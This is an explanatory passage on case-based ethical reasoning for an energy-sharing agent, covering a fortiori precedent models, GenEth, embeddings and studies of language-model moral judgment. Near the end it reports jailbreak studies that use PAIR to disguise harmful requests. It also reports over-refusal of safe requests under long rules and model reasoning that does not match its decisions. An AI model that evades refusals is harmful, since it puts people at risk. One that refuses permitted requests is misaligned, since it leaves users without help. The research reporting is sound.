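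The agent also needs a rule for when to reuse the user's choice. Chaput first tried grouping dilemmas automatically by the distance between their situations, but the program created far too many groups. Chaput also notes that differences of the same size can matter differently to a user, who may see no difference between 2:00 and 2:01 in the morning but an important one between 49% and 50% comfort. So the agent asks the user to set a lower and an upper bound for each observation, and it repeats the chosen action whenever all of a dilemma's observations fall within their bounds.

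A choice with bounds is much like a stored case, except that the person who made the decision also specifies which situations it applies to. A user might choose 600 Wh for cold evenings when the neighbourhood has at least a certain amount of energy, and the agent would ask again when there was less. Chaput tested this as the only user, with thresholds so high that all 10,000 steps were dilemmas. The agent asked for help 42 times, mostly in the first 50 steps. One early answer covered about 800 later situations that Chaput had not seen when choosing the action and the bounds.

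## Using order and learned bounds instead of distance

In Chaput's system, the user set bounds by hand on how far a choice extended. An agent can infer some bounds itself if it is given whether more or less of each feature is better. If consuming 500 Wh was ethical on some evening, and using less energy is never worse, then consuming 400 Wh that evening would also have been ethical. This inference doesn't require specifying how similar 400 and 500 are, or how much the difference matters.

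A fortiori reasoning gives a new case the verdict of an old one when the new case is at least as strong for that verdict in every respect. The philosopher John Horty proposed a formal version in 2011, which he called the result model, to describe how precedents bind courts. He extended it to quantities in 2019.

### At least as strong on every dimension

The extended model uses dimensions, features whose values are ordered by how strongly they favour one verdict over the other. As van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a stored case G with verdict s forces the same verdict on a new case F if

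G(d) ⪯ₛ F(d) for every dimension d,

which means that F's value on each dimension favours s at least as much as G's does. In their example, a judge has classed a 30-year-old with 5 previous offences as likely to reoffend. If youth and previous offences both point towards high risk, the judge must say the same of a 24-year-old with 10 offences. The precedent does not settle the case of a 45-year-old with 7, who has more offences but is older.

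In the energy case, the verdict that 500 Wh was ethical implies that every smaller amount is ethical too, but it doesn't settle 600 Wh. If the agent has also stored 700 Wh as unethical on the same kind of evening, every larger amount is unethical, and the amounts from 501 to 699 Wh remain undecided. If the true limit is 550 Wh, an agent that copies the label of the nearest case gets every amount from 551 to 599 Wh wrong. An agent using the result model gives no verdict on those amounts and can ask a person instead. If it always asks about the middle of the undecided range, it needs at most eight answers to find the limit to the watt-hour, though only for that kind of evening.

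The model also handles the two cases whose order depended on the builder's units and weights. Consuming 580 Wh was unethical in case A, and consuming 500 Wh was ethical in case B. Suppose a lighter load on the grid, colder weather and lower consumption all favour "ethical". The new action is to consume 600 Wh with the grid at 90% and the temperature at 0 °C.

| Dimension | New case | Compared with B, for "ethical" | Compared with A, for "unethical" |
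|---|---|---|---|
| Grid load | 90% | Weaker (B: 70%) | Stronger (A: 88%) |
| Temperature | 0 °C | Stronger (B: 1 °C) | Weaker (A: 12 °C) |
| Consumption | 600 Wh | Weaker (B: 500 Wh) | Stronger (A: 580 Wh) |

Neither case determines the verdict, whether the builder measures energy in watt-hours or kilowatt-hours. If it had been 14 °C outside, the new case would have been stronger than A for "unethical" on all three dimensions, so the verdict would have been "unethical".

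It is reasonable for the agent to give no answer here, but this will happen often. A new case has to match or beat an old one on every dimension, and each added dimension makes doing so harder. If ten dimensions are unrelated, a randomly chosen case is at least as strong as another on all ten only about once in 1,024 times.

Forced verdicts are safe to store, however. An agent that copies verdicts to nearby cases can drift from 500 Wh to 1,000 Wh, but one that uses the result model can't, because the 400 Wh case forces only verdicts that the 500 Wh case already forced. Van Woerkom and colleagues call the cases that no other case forces "landmarks", and only these add to what the agent can infer.

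### When less is worse

The model depends on the builder giving each dimension the right direction. For example, "using less energy is never worse" is false for a household that needs heat. If using 500 Wh was ethical in a frail person's home on a freezing night, the model must also classify using 50 Wh, or no heating at all, as ethical, though either could make the person ill.

The builder could replace the amount with two dimensions with clearer directions: how far consumption exceeds the household's fair share, and how far it falls short of what the household needs. Suppose the fair share is 550 Wh and the need is 450 Wh. The 500 Wh case has no excess and no shortfall, so every amount from 450 to 550 Wh must also be labelled "ethical". The case does not settle 400 Wh, which leaves the household 50 Wh short, or 600 Wh, which is 50 Wh over. This is a better answer, but it requires the builder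 to know both the household's fair share and its need.

Some features have no natural direction. In the model, a builder can leave their values unranked, so that a verdict on energy for heating never binds a decision about energy for cooking. The builder then does not have to guess at a ranking, but more cases remain undecided.

A direction can also depend on the other dimensions, as when heat and rain each count against going for a run but together favour it. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote a version of this example by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor and warn that the result model may then force a wrong verdict. If the builder treats heat and rain as each counting against a run, a verdict of "don't run" on a hot, dry day forces "don't run" on a hot, rainy one. A weighted distance made the same mistake, but with the result model the builder can detect it once someone supplies the right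 verdict for the hot, rainy day. The two cases then contradict each other, which shows that one of the directions or verdicts is wrong.

### Using the judge's reason

Horty's result model uses only the verdict in a precedent, while his reason model also uses the judge's reason for it. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a trade secret dispute. It describes cases by factors, each of which is either present or absent and favours one side. The defendant had deceived the plaintiff to get the secret, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. In the defendant's favour, the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The judge found for the plaintiff because of the deception.

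Under the result model, this shows that deception and security measures together outweigh the defendant's two factors, while under the reason model it shows that deception alone does. So if another plaintiff was deceived but had taken no security measures, and the information was again available elsewhere, the reason model requires a verdict for the plaintiff and the result model leaves the case open. A later judge can still decide differently if the new case contains a factor for the defendant that the old one lacked, for example that anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart.

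With the reason model, an energy agent could sometimes apply a verdict to a larger amount of energy. Suppose a household with a sick member used 500 Wh, more than the neighbourhood average, and the judge approved because a solar surplus covered it. The judge thereby ranked "a surplus covers it" above "more than average". If a healthy household now wants 600 Wh, and the surplus covers that too, the agent must approve. The result model would not require this, because the second household has no sick member. The verdict extends to 600 Wh only because the builder described both amounts by the same factors. If 600 Wh would also overload a cable, that is a new factor against approval, and the precedent no longer determines the verdict.

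Ilaria Canavotto and Horty have proposed building a machine's norms out of such decisions. Canavotto (2023), in the talk *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, compares the process to the growth of the common law. Different people can contribute, one decision at a time, each responding to particular circumstances. Canavotto suggests a robot childminder as a possible application. For the energy agent, residents would decide what it should do on particular evenings and give their reasons, so nobody would have to write a complete theory of fair energy use. The agent would accept a new decision only if it was consistent with the priorities already on record.

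The proposal gives a lot of power to whoever decides first. If an early decision ranks a heated swimming pool above a neighbour's shortage, later residents must follow that ranking unless they can point to a relevant difference or someone has the authority to overrule it. Courts accept this partly for predictability. A neighbourhood might prefer to let a majority revise old rankings, but the agent would then need to re-examine every verdict that depended on a revised ranking.

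*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) uses similar feedback in a design for AI agents that separates reasoning about what is permissible from pursuing goals. When the agent does something wrong, a moral adviser names the action it should have taken and the reason. In one example, a patient tells an AI therapist that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The agent does nothing because it has a rule to keep the patient's location private. The adviser says it should have reported the danger, and the agent adds the danger as a reason to report and ranks it above privacy.

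The patient then asks the agent not to intervene. No one has ranked the danger against the patient's wishes, so the moral part of the agent permits either action and the goal-pursuing part chooses. The Casuist BDI-Agent also relied on its goals when no stored case applied, but Jahn and colleagues' agent chooses only among actions that some moral reason supports. They have built two proof-of-concept versions but have not yet studied how well the design works with advice from real overseers.

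Reasons can also depend on other reasons. Van Woerkom's (2025) doctoral thesis, also called *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, gives the example of a judge who weighs a defendant's risk of reoffending when deciding on bail, but first has to assess that risk from facts such as a criminal record. An energy agent might similarly use one precedent to establish that a household is in need and another to establish that need outweighs a short supply, even if neither precedent forces a verdict on the new case as a whole. Legal theorists disagree about whether these intermediate steps should matter. Trevor Bench-Capon argues that they have no role in how precedents bind, and Canavotto and Horty argue against him in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. A drawback of using several steps is that a new case can cancel a verdict that the old cases forced, which never happens in the plain result model.

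### Why outcomes make poor precedents

To test how well real data fit a fortiori reasoning, van Woerkom and colleagues applied the result model to records of people US authorities had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Removing duplicates and incomplete rows left 5,873 cases. Each case listed the person's age, sex, number of previous offences, type of charge, and days in jail and in custody. The outcome was whether the person had reoffended within two years, rather than a verdict.

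They set the directions using logistic regression, which estimates whether a feature makes an outcome more or less likely. They counted a case as consistent if no other case forced the opposite outcome on it. Only 473 of the 5,873 cases (8%) were consistent.

A few unusual cases caused most of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man who did not reoffend despite 11 previous offences and 70 days in jail. Because he seemed so likely to reoffend, his case forces "will not reoffend" on about 4,000 others, 1,765 of whom did reoffend. Another was a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences and a minor charge who did reoffend. Her case forces "will reoffend" on 2,296 people who did not. Together, the two cases contradict 69% of the data.

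The team then kept only age and previous offences and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. The relabelled set was fully consistent, and six landmarks were enough to force the label of every other case.

Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that a judgment of risk should set a precedent, but whether someone reoffends does not. A judge who rates an older woman with a clean record as high risk ought to give a younger person with a long record the same rating. But if the woman reoffends, that does not make other people more likely to do so.

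The argument is convincing, but the relabelled data add little evidence for it. The rule's answer never changes from "yes" to "no" as a person gets younger or has more offences, so any set of cases it labels must be consistent. Human judges are less consistent than a rule, and the experiment doesn't show by how much.

The distinction matters to anyone who builds a case base by acting first and scoring afterwards, as Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee did. Suppose a household used 1,500 Wh on a very strained evening, and nobody went short because half the neighbours happened to be away. If the agent scores the result, it stores "ethical". The result model must then label as ethical every smaller amount on every less strained evening that was at least as cold. One lucky result would permit most of what the household might want to do. With a nearest-case rule, the same mistake would affect only similar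 evenings.

So the verdict should be someone's judgment of the action, based on what the agent could have known at the time. All verdicts also have to follow roughly the same standard. If a strict resident called 400 Wh unethical and a lenient one called 500 Wh ethical on identical evenings, the case base would force both verdicts on every amount from 400 to 500 Wh.

Learned directions need checking too. In the regression on the recidivism data, being male counted towards reoffending. That may help predict crime, but many people would object if a judge gave it as a reason for refusing bail. An energy agent could likewise learn from past verdicts to count living in a certain street against a household.

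### Trade-off lines

An agent that has no verdict on 600 Wh must still act when the household wants heat and nobody is available to ask. It can fill such gaps by estimating how much of one dimension makes up for a lack of another.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, show how to do this with the question of whether a stolen trade secret gave the thief a competitive advantage. In one imagined precedent, the thief saved $500,000 and 8 months of work. In another, the savings were only $100,000 but 24 months. Courts found an advantage in both. With money in units of $100,000, a straight line through the two precedents is

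4 × money + months = 28.

If a new defendant saved $300,000 and 18 months, the left side is 12 + 18 = 30, which is above 28, so there was an advantage. The result model could not have decided the case, because the new defendant saved less money than the defendant in one precedent and less time than the defendant in the other.

The energy agent could draw a line between consumption and spare capacity. Suppose residents judged 300 Wh to be just acceptable when the neighbourhood had 10% of its capacity to spare, and 700 Wh just acceptable when it had 50%. The line through these points is

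limit = 200 Wh + 10 Wh × (percentage of capacity to spare).

600 Wh would be unethical at 30%, where the limit is 500 Wh, but ethical at 45%, where the limit is 650 Wh. The agent can now answer the original question, and residents can read and dispute how the answer depends on the situation.

It also depends on the limit rising steadily between the two precedents. If a local cable can't safely carry more than 300 Wh per household until half the capacity is free, the line permits 600 Wh at 45% when the true limit is still 300 Wh. Bench-Capon and Atkinson recommend testing a line with critical questions, such as whether any precedent falls on the wrong side of it. A case in which a thief saved $400,000 and 13 months, and the court found no advantage, would score 29 and show that a straight line was too simple. Another question is whether the line should be looser, since two precedents show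 that certain savings were enough, but not that slightly smaller savings would have been too little. The residents' answer "just acceptable" is therefore more useful than "ethical", because it shows that a case is on the limit and not just somewhere on the right side of it.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson doubt that their methods apply to all practical choices. A group choosing a restaurant has no duty to choose as it did last time and may want a change. Sharing energy seems closer to law in this respect, since a household that got 600 Wh less than its neighbour in the same circumstances could fairly complain.

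### Falling back on similarity

The agent could also use a fortiori reasoning where it gives an answer and similarity where it doesn't. A Dutch master's thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, tested a combination of the two on decisions by the national driving licence authority, which judges whether people with health problems are fit to drive. A fortiori reasoning alone gave no decision for a significant number of people. The combined model was meant to fix this, but it matched human decisions less well than similarity alone.

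This is a little surprising, because a fortiori verdicts might be expected to be the most reliable. Perhaps the past decisions were inconsistent, as in the recidivism data, so that one unusual decision could override many similar ones. The thesis suggests trying simpler data. The health problems that affect fitness to drive may also interact, as rain and heat do, which would make some of the forced verdicts wrong.

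Similarity would not help much with the energy agent's original gap, because 600 Wh is equally close to the stored ethical case of 500 Wh and the stored unethical case of 700 Wh.

### Learning minimum differences from ethicists

Anderson and Anderson's GenEth program, described in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), generalises further from its cases. It builds on the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which bind a person unless a weightier duty overrides them. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty takes priority, and GenEth is designed to learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

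A whole number represents how far an action satisfies a duty, or violates it if the number is negative. Each case compares two actions. For each duty, the program subtracts the worse action's number from the better one's to find how much more or less the better action satisfies that duty.

Suppose the energy agent has duties to keep the household warm and to leave enough for the neighbours. On one evening, with a frail person at home, ethicists prefer 600 Wh to 500 Wh. The 600 Wh option is 2 degrees better for warmth and 1 degree worse for the neighbours, so the case is (2, −1). On another evening they prefer 500 Wh, which is 1 degree worse for warmth and 2 degrees better for the neighbours, so the case is (−1, 2). GenEth also reverses each case to produce (−2, 1) and (1, −2), which the principle must reject.

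The program begins with a principle that accepts every comparison. It then raises the minimum difference for one duty or another until the principle rejects all the reversed cases and still accepts the originals. In this example, one principle that does so is:

prefer an action if its difference in warmth is at least −1 and its difference for the neighbours is at least −1.

If 600 Wh is 1 degree better than the other amount for warmth and 1 degree worse for the neighbours, the condition holds whichever amount comes first. GenEth treats such actions as equally good, so the agent may choose either.

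Anderson and Anderson's own example is a car that can take control from its driver. From six cases, GenEth learned to prefer an action if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is at least 1 degree better at staying in lane, at preventing a collision or at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is at least 1 degree better at keeping to the speed limit and no more than 1 degree worse at preventing harm.
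- It is no more than 1 degree worse at staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

If the driver is speeding for no good reason, taking control is 4 degrees better for the speed limit and no worse for preventing harm, so the car takes over. If the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, taking control is 2 degrees better for the speed limit but 2 degrees worse for preventing harm, so the speed condition fails and the car leaves the driver in charge.

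Each condition is a fortiori, because an action that meets it will still meet it after improving on any duty. But the result model extends its cases only as far as the order requires, while GenEth extends them as far as it can without contradicting any of them. Suppose taking control would keep the car in its lane but injure someone, so that it is 2 degrees better for staying in lane and 2 degrees worse for preventing harm. Under the driving principle, taking control meets the lane condition and leaving the driver in charge meets the harm condition. GenEth therefore counts the two actions as equally good, and the car could choose to injure the person. A fortiori reasoning from the same six cases would give no verdict, because none of them set lane-keeping against someone's safety.

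Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. But someone would have to think of those cases, and the program gives a definite answer without indicating that any are missing.

Five ethicists evaluated GenEth by answering 28 multiple-choice questions about driving, medication reminders, search and rescue, and whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and on every question a majority agreed with it.

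These figures overstate the program's performance. It had learned from 60% of the questions, so only about 11 were new to it. One of the ethicists had also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. This is still high, and it supports Anderson and Anderson's view that ethicists often agree about how machines should treat people. They add that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus, which might rule out many decisions about fair shares of energy.

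### Who assigns the duty values

GenEth's principles compare degrees of duty, so someone has to convert each situation into degrees. During training, an ethicist enters the relevant features of each case and how strongly each is present. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist for a distinguishing feature or a finer scale. For example, an ethicist who gave 600 Wh the same numbers at noon and on a winter evening, but approved of it only at noon, would have to add a feature such as scarcity of supply.

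A working agent needs to calculate duty values without an ethicist present. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a care robot that answers ten yes-or-no questions about its surroundings, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, a series of branching tests, turns the answers into a value for each of seven duties under each of six possible actions, or 42 numbers for each situation. The program learned the tree from examples provided by the project's ethicist. The ethicist therefore decided how bad each action was for each duty, and GenEth's principle determined only what to do when the duties conflicted.

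An earlier robot that reminded patients to take their medication calculated some of its duty values from physical quantities. An overseer entered the greatest harm a missed dose could cause and how many hours that harm would take to occur, and the robot raised the duty's value as time passed. An energy agent could similarly use the number of hours until a cold flat becomes dangerous.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, point out that a robot's choice to stay awake instead of sleeping already has an ethical side, because it uses more energy. Their medication principle includes no duty covering energy use. To add one, an ethicist would have to say how many degrees an extra 100 Wh counts for. Their scale for harm runs only from −1 to +1. On a scale that short, 100 Wh may count as nothing or as a whole degree, and the difference could change which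 action the principle selects.

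## Letting a language model compare and adapt cases

An ethicist who trains GenEth has to turn every situation into degrees of duty. With a large language model, nobody has to choose features, weights or a scale. The model can take a description such as "it was freezing, supplies were short, and the household used 500 Wh to heat a sick child's room", along with tonight's plan to use 600 Wh, and produce a verdict with reasons.

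The agent still needs a way to find similar cases and a way to adapt their verdicts. To find similar cases, it can compare texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Alternatively, the builder can give the model several cases and let it judge which are relevant. To adapt a verdict, the model writes out its reasoning instead of applying a rule such as "100 Wh more lowers the score by 0.1". *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* describes a system of this kind for engineering tasks. It adds lessons from past cases to the description of a new task, then writes new lessons that other agents can also use. If ethical agents shared lessons this way, one agent's mistake about 600 Wh would reach all of them.

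### Similar words and opposite verdicts

Builders usually compare two embeddings, x and y, by their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The agent can use 1 minus the similarity as its distance.

A few words can reverse a verdict while barely changing the embedding. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes dilemmas whose circumstances the researchers altered in morally relevant ways without changing the available actions. The altered dilemmas had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. An agent with a retrieval threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept most of the originals as precedents for the altered versions. Retrieving them is reasonable, but copying their verdicts would ignore the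 changed circumstances.

Embeddings also handle numbers badly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used embedding models on invented financial texts and found that they generally captured numerical details poorly. As an example of a difference that matters, they compare a company's market share growing by 2% with it growing by 20%. The difference between 500 and 600 Wh is much smaller. A builder could store the amount as a separate number, but would then need the hand-built distance again.

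Embeddings may also pick up differences that should not count. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tests whether models represent moral goodness separately from other kinds of goodness. It finds a "moral direction" in commercial embeddings by subtracting the embeddings of phrases such as "unethical" from those of phrases such as "ethical", and does the same for good grammar and economic value. In OpenAI's embeddings, the moral direction was almost uncorrelated with the economic one (−0.06), but not with the grammatical one. If an energy agent used such embeddings, a resident's clumsily written account of a generous act might end up closer to the unethical cases.

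Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, studied the numbers that 23 language models compute internally as they read. For each of ten moral categories, such as care and harm, they averaged the numbers for the most typical actions to get a prototype, much as a user of Peterson's method can average several paradigm cases. They then compared opposing prototypes. The prototypes for care and harm had a positive similarity in 18 of the 23 models, and those for subversion and respect for authority did in 21. Sanctity and degradation were the only pair that pointed in opposite directions in every model.

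This overlap is less damaging than it sounds, because care and harm both concern people's welfare, and an agent looking for precedents about a neighbour's heating should find cases of both. Li and colleagues' second result is more worrying. They tested whether actions closer to a prototype were those people had rated as more typical, so that a killing, for instance, would be closer to the harm prototype than a slap. The correlation averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55, even at each model's best layer. Part of the shortfall may be noise, because each rating came from a single person, but a distance like this would still be a poor guide to how serious a wrong is.

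The team then trained four models on 251,334 human moral judgments in two ways. Standard training on preferred answers quickly raised the models' accuracy on moral questions to between 69% and 78%, but hardly changed which actions they represented as similar. Training on similarities derived from the human judgments raised the correlation between those similarities and the models' own from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28, but improved accuracy only slightly. So a model that gives good verdicts may not retrieve good precedents.

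Training on similarities also made four of the models better at refusing disguised harmful requests, including one that was already hard to fool. On one benchmark, attacks on the smallest model succeeded 14.7% of the time instead of 26.2%, while training on answers made it more vulnerable. A version trained on shuffled judgments achieved about a fifth of the improvement, so not all of it came from moral content.

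### Asking the model what matters

If the builder lets the model choose the relevant features, the model must first identify them. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that many tests of moral competence may overstate what models can do, because their scenarios already point out the moral features. Truth-Teller's records also pointed out these features for it.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more demanding test, in which researchers added morally irrelevant details to cases and asked eight recent models to list the relevant features. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. This is encouraging, although the researchers measured content by embedding similarity, which might have changed little even if a model had replaced "the neighbour has enough heat" with "the neighbour has too little heat".

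Even if a model lists the right features, its verdict can depend on something else. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) includes an experiment with everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Irrelevant text changed some of the verdicts, but the moral considerations the models cited did not meaningfully shift. A resident could not tell from the explanations which verdicts the irrelevant text had changed.

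*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to find doubtful verdicts. The study used 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum and nearly 30,000 altered versions. Verdicts were most likely to flip on dilemmas where the model had given different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. An energy agent could therefore put the 600 Wh question to its model several times and refer the decision to a person if the answers differed, although matching answers would not show that the verdict was right.

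Written instructions, such as "lower the score when supplies are short, except for medical needs", may not make the model's judgments consistent. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examines models that judge whether an AI system's behaviour complies with a written policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should. But moving an exception to a different place in the policy, without changing its meaning, also changed about 6% to 9% of verdicts. A household's right to 600 Wh could therefore depend on whether the medical exception came first or last.

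### Changing only the amount

Answering the question about 600 Wh requires a test in which only a quantity changes. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for honesty. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can accept the praise or correct the manager and lose a raise, which ranges from $1,000 to $100,000. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and tended to favour it less as the raise grew.

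The models therefore respond to the size of a quantity, at least on average. This is not enough for the energy agent, which also needs the response to be the right size and to change sharply at 550 Wh if there is a limit there. Verdicts on some individual dilemmas could also go back and forth as the cost increases, even if the trend across many dilemmas is downward.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning leads to the answer that follows it. They cut off one model's reasoning just before it revealed the decision and asked another model to predict that decision. The predictions were about 97% correct when the first model recommended honesty, but only about 53% when it recommended deception, which is no better than guessing. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons. The recommendations to deceive often flipped when the researchers reworded the dilemma.

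If an agent adapts a case with a rule that deducts 0.1 for every 100 Wh, that rule determines the new score, and residents who disagree with the rule can change it. A language model's explanation of the extra 100 Wh may sound just as clear without being what produced the verdict, so correcting the explanation might not change how the agent decides.

Asking the model for a score instead of a choice brings another difficulty. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes models rating how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When the models rated each amount on its own, the ratings flattened out as the amounts grew. They followed a curve in which the rating is proportional to

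amount^ρ,

with ρ between 0.01 and 0.37 for the nine models that had been through the usual training after learning from raw text. If ρ were 1, doubling the amount would double the rating.

The experiment was about money, but suppose a model rated the harm from energy use in the same way. If energy use rose by 20%, from 500 to 600 Wh, the rated harm would rise by about 7% with ρ = 0.37 and by about 0.2% with ρ = 0.01. The agent would treat the two amounts as nearly the same, even if the actual harm were proportional to the energy used. The builder could show the model both amounts together and ask how much worse the larger one is, which would at least draw attention to the difference.

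### Letting the model read and a program decide

Another option is to use the language model only to extract factors from the text and leave the comparison to a formal method. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues tried this with invented credit card applications in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025). Their method starts from a default outcome, such as rejection. A stored case applies only if the new case has all its factors, and a more detailed case can overrule a less detailed one that had the opposite outcome.

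For example, one applicant with a limited credit history was rejected. Another had a limited history and a low income but a long employment record, and was approved. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approved case doesn't count because it includes factors the new applicant lacks, so the answer is rejection.

Each new application in the experiment had between 6 and 10 factors, and the ten stored cases were described in ordinary prose. The researchers compared their combined system with a language model that received everything in a single prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached the same outcome as the formal method, averaged over the two possible defaults.

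| Method | 6 factors | 8 factors | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no method given | 57% | 54% | 49% |
| Single prompt, method explained | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| Model extracts factors, program decides | 35% | 70% | 97% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that language models can handle a few factors but struggle with many, and that formal reasoning then becomes important. The first part of that conclusion is generous, since random guessing between the two possible outcomes would score 50%. Answers were also marked correct only if they agreed with a method that ignores whether a factor favours or opposes approval. The models sometimes counted the points for and against instead, which is a different but defensible way to decide.

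The combined system succeeded with ten factors in large part because an application with all ten covers every stored case, which makes them all relevant. With six factors, only about 6% of stored cases are relevant. The language model tended to call cases relevant when they weren't, a mistake it could not make with ten factors. An energy agent's case base would be more like the six-factor condition, with most of its stored evenings irrelevant to tonight. Even when a case was relevant, the models extracted its factors correctly only about 80% of the time. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks, but the builder would need to check this on cases where most precedents don't apply.

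### Building a repository of cases

Language models can also help write the cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to collect cases that show how an AI system should answer difficult questions, and they tried it on legal advice. Their cases are questions to the system, and the actions to judge are its possible responses.

They began with 33 "seed" cases, many from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data and runs advertisements asks for a legal strategy. The team wrote five types of response: warning that the question may violate the content policy, declining to answer, giving general advice, giving specific advice with facts, and asking a follow-up question. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which types were appropriate and what their answers depended on. For the game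 company, the experts mentioned where it operated, whether minors played its games, what data it collected, what its terms of service said, and whether its advertisers also collected data.

Next, GPT-4 wrote variations on the seed cases. It received a case, one of the experts' dimensions and a step size n. A larger n produces more variations with smaller differences between them. When n was 3 and the dimension was the advertisers' data collection, GPT-4 wrote one version in which the advertisers collected no data, one in which they kept the data they collected to themselves, and one in which they shared it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response is, from 1 to 5, and can edit cases that make no sense.

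For the energy agent, the seed could be the 500 Wh case and the dimension could be consumption. A model would write versions with 450, 500, 550 and 600 Wh, and residents would judge each one. If they accepted 550 Wh and rejected 600 Wh, the builder would know roughly where the limit was without deriving it from a theory.

Changing one dimension at a time leaves out how dimensions combine, which was Kagan's objection to arguing from pairs of cases. With five dimensions and three values for each, this method gives 15 variations on a seed, but there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Residents who judged only the 15 might never consider 600 Wh for a sick child during a shortage. Feng and colleagues also suggest that cases on which people take no firm stance may make poor precedents. That is reasonable if people don't care about the outcome, but cases near a limit will also divide opinion, and those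 cases show where the limit is.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives a legal argument for case repositories. If developers tell a model to be "fair", the model fills in the meaning from its training data, and nobody can be sure how it will apply the word to a new situation. A set of decided cases makes the meaning more definite. People can also agree on a case without agreeing on why, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". Toulmin saw the same thing on the commission on research ethics.

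Caputo also sees serious gaps. The experts choose the dimensions before the public is involved, so a consideration that no expert mentions never varies. Any two cases are also alike and unlike in countless ways, and the repository does not determine which likenesses the model will rely on, so the old problem of adaptation knowledge remains, hidden inside the model. Settling the choice by adding cases would mean covering nearly every possible situation.

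Caputo's remedy is to let the public choose principles, have a model generate cases that test them, and ask people to judge the cases and explain their verdicts. Cases on which people with different principles agree would serve as fixed points. The public should also be able to correct how a model extends its cases, as Congress can pass a law to overturn a court's decision. The explanations would help by showing which differences between cases mattered to people. But the fixed points would cover only cases people already agree on, and residents may well disagree about fair shares of energy.

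Caputo wrote most of the essay in spring 2024, when nobody had yet used the repository approach to train a language model, and has since begun working with the team behind that approach.

### Cases against detailed rules

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared cases with rules. They started from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They gave three models harmful requests under three conditions: with no safety instructions, with a long set of detailed rules, and with a short, simple set of rules plus example cases. They also disguised the requests with PAIR, a method for getting round a model's refusals. The table shows the harmful score, which is higher when the model gives more useful help with a harmful request.

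| Model | Requests | No instructions | Detailed rules | Short rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Plain | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Disguised | 38.41 | 63.78 | 58.22 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Plain | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Disguised | 31.59 | 50.05 | 48.00 |
| Deepthought-8B | Plain | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B | Disguised | 69.31 | 41.19 | 38.50 |

The cases did better than the detailed rules in every row. However, when the requests were disguised, both LLaMA models helped less with harmful requests if they were given no instructions. The detailed rules also made all three models refuse more safe requests, such as a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. Jin and colleagues suspect that long rules lead a model to match words against a list of dangers, so it refuses requests over harmless words and misses dangers not on the list.

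It is unclear how much the cases helped, because the condition with cases also had shorter rules and no condition had the short rules alone. The models may have just done worse with long instructions. All three date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models, which can follow much longer instructions.

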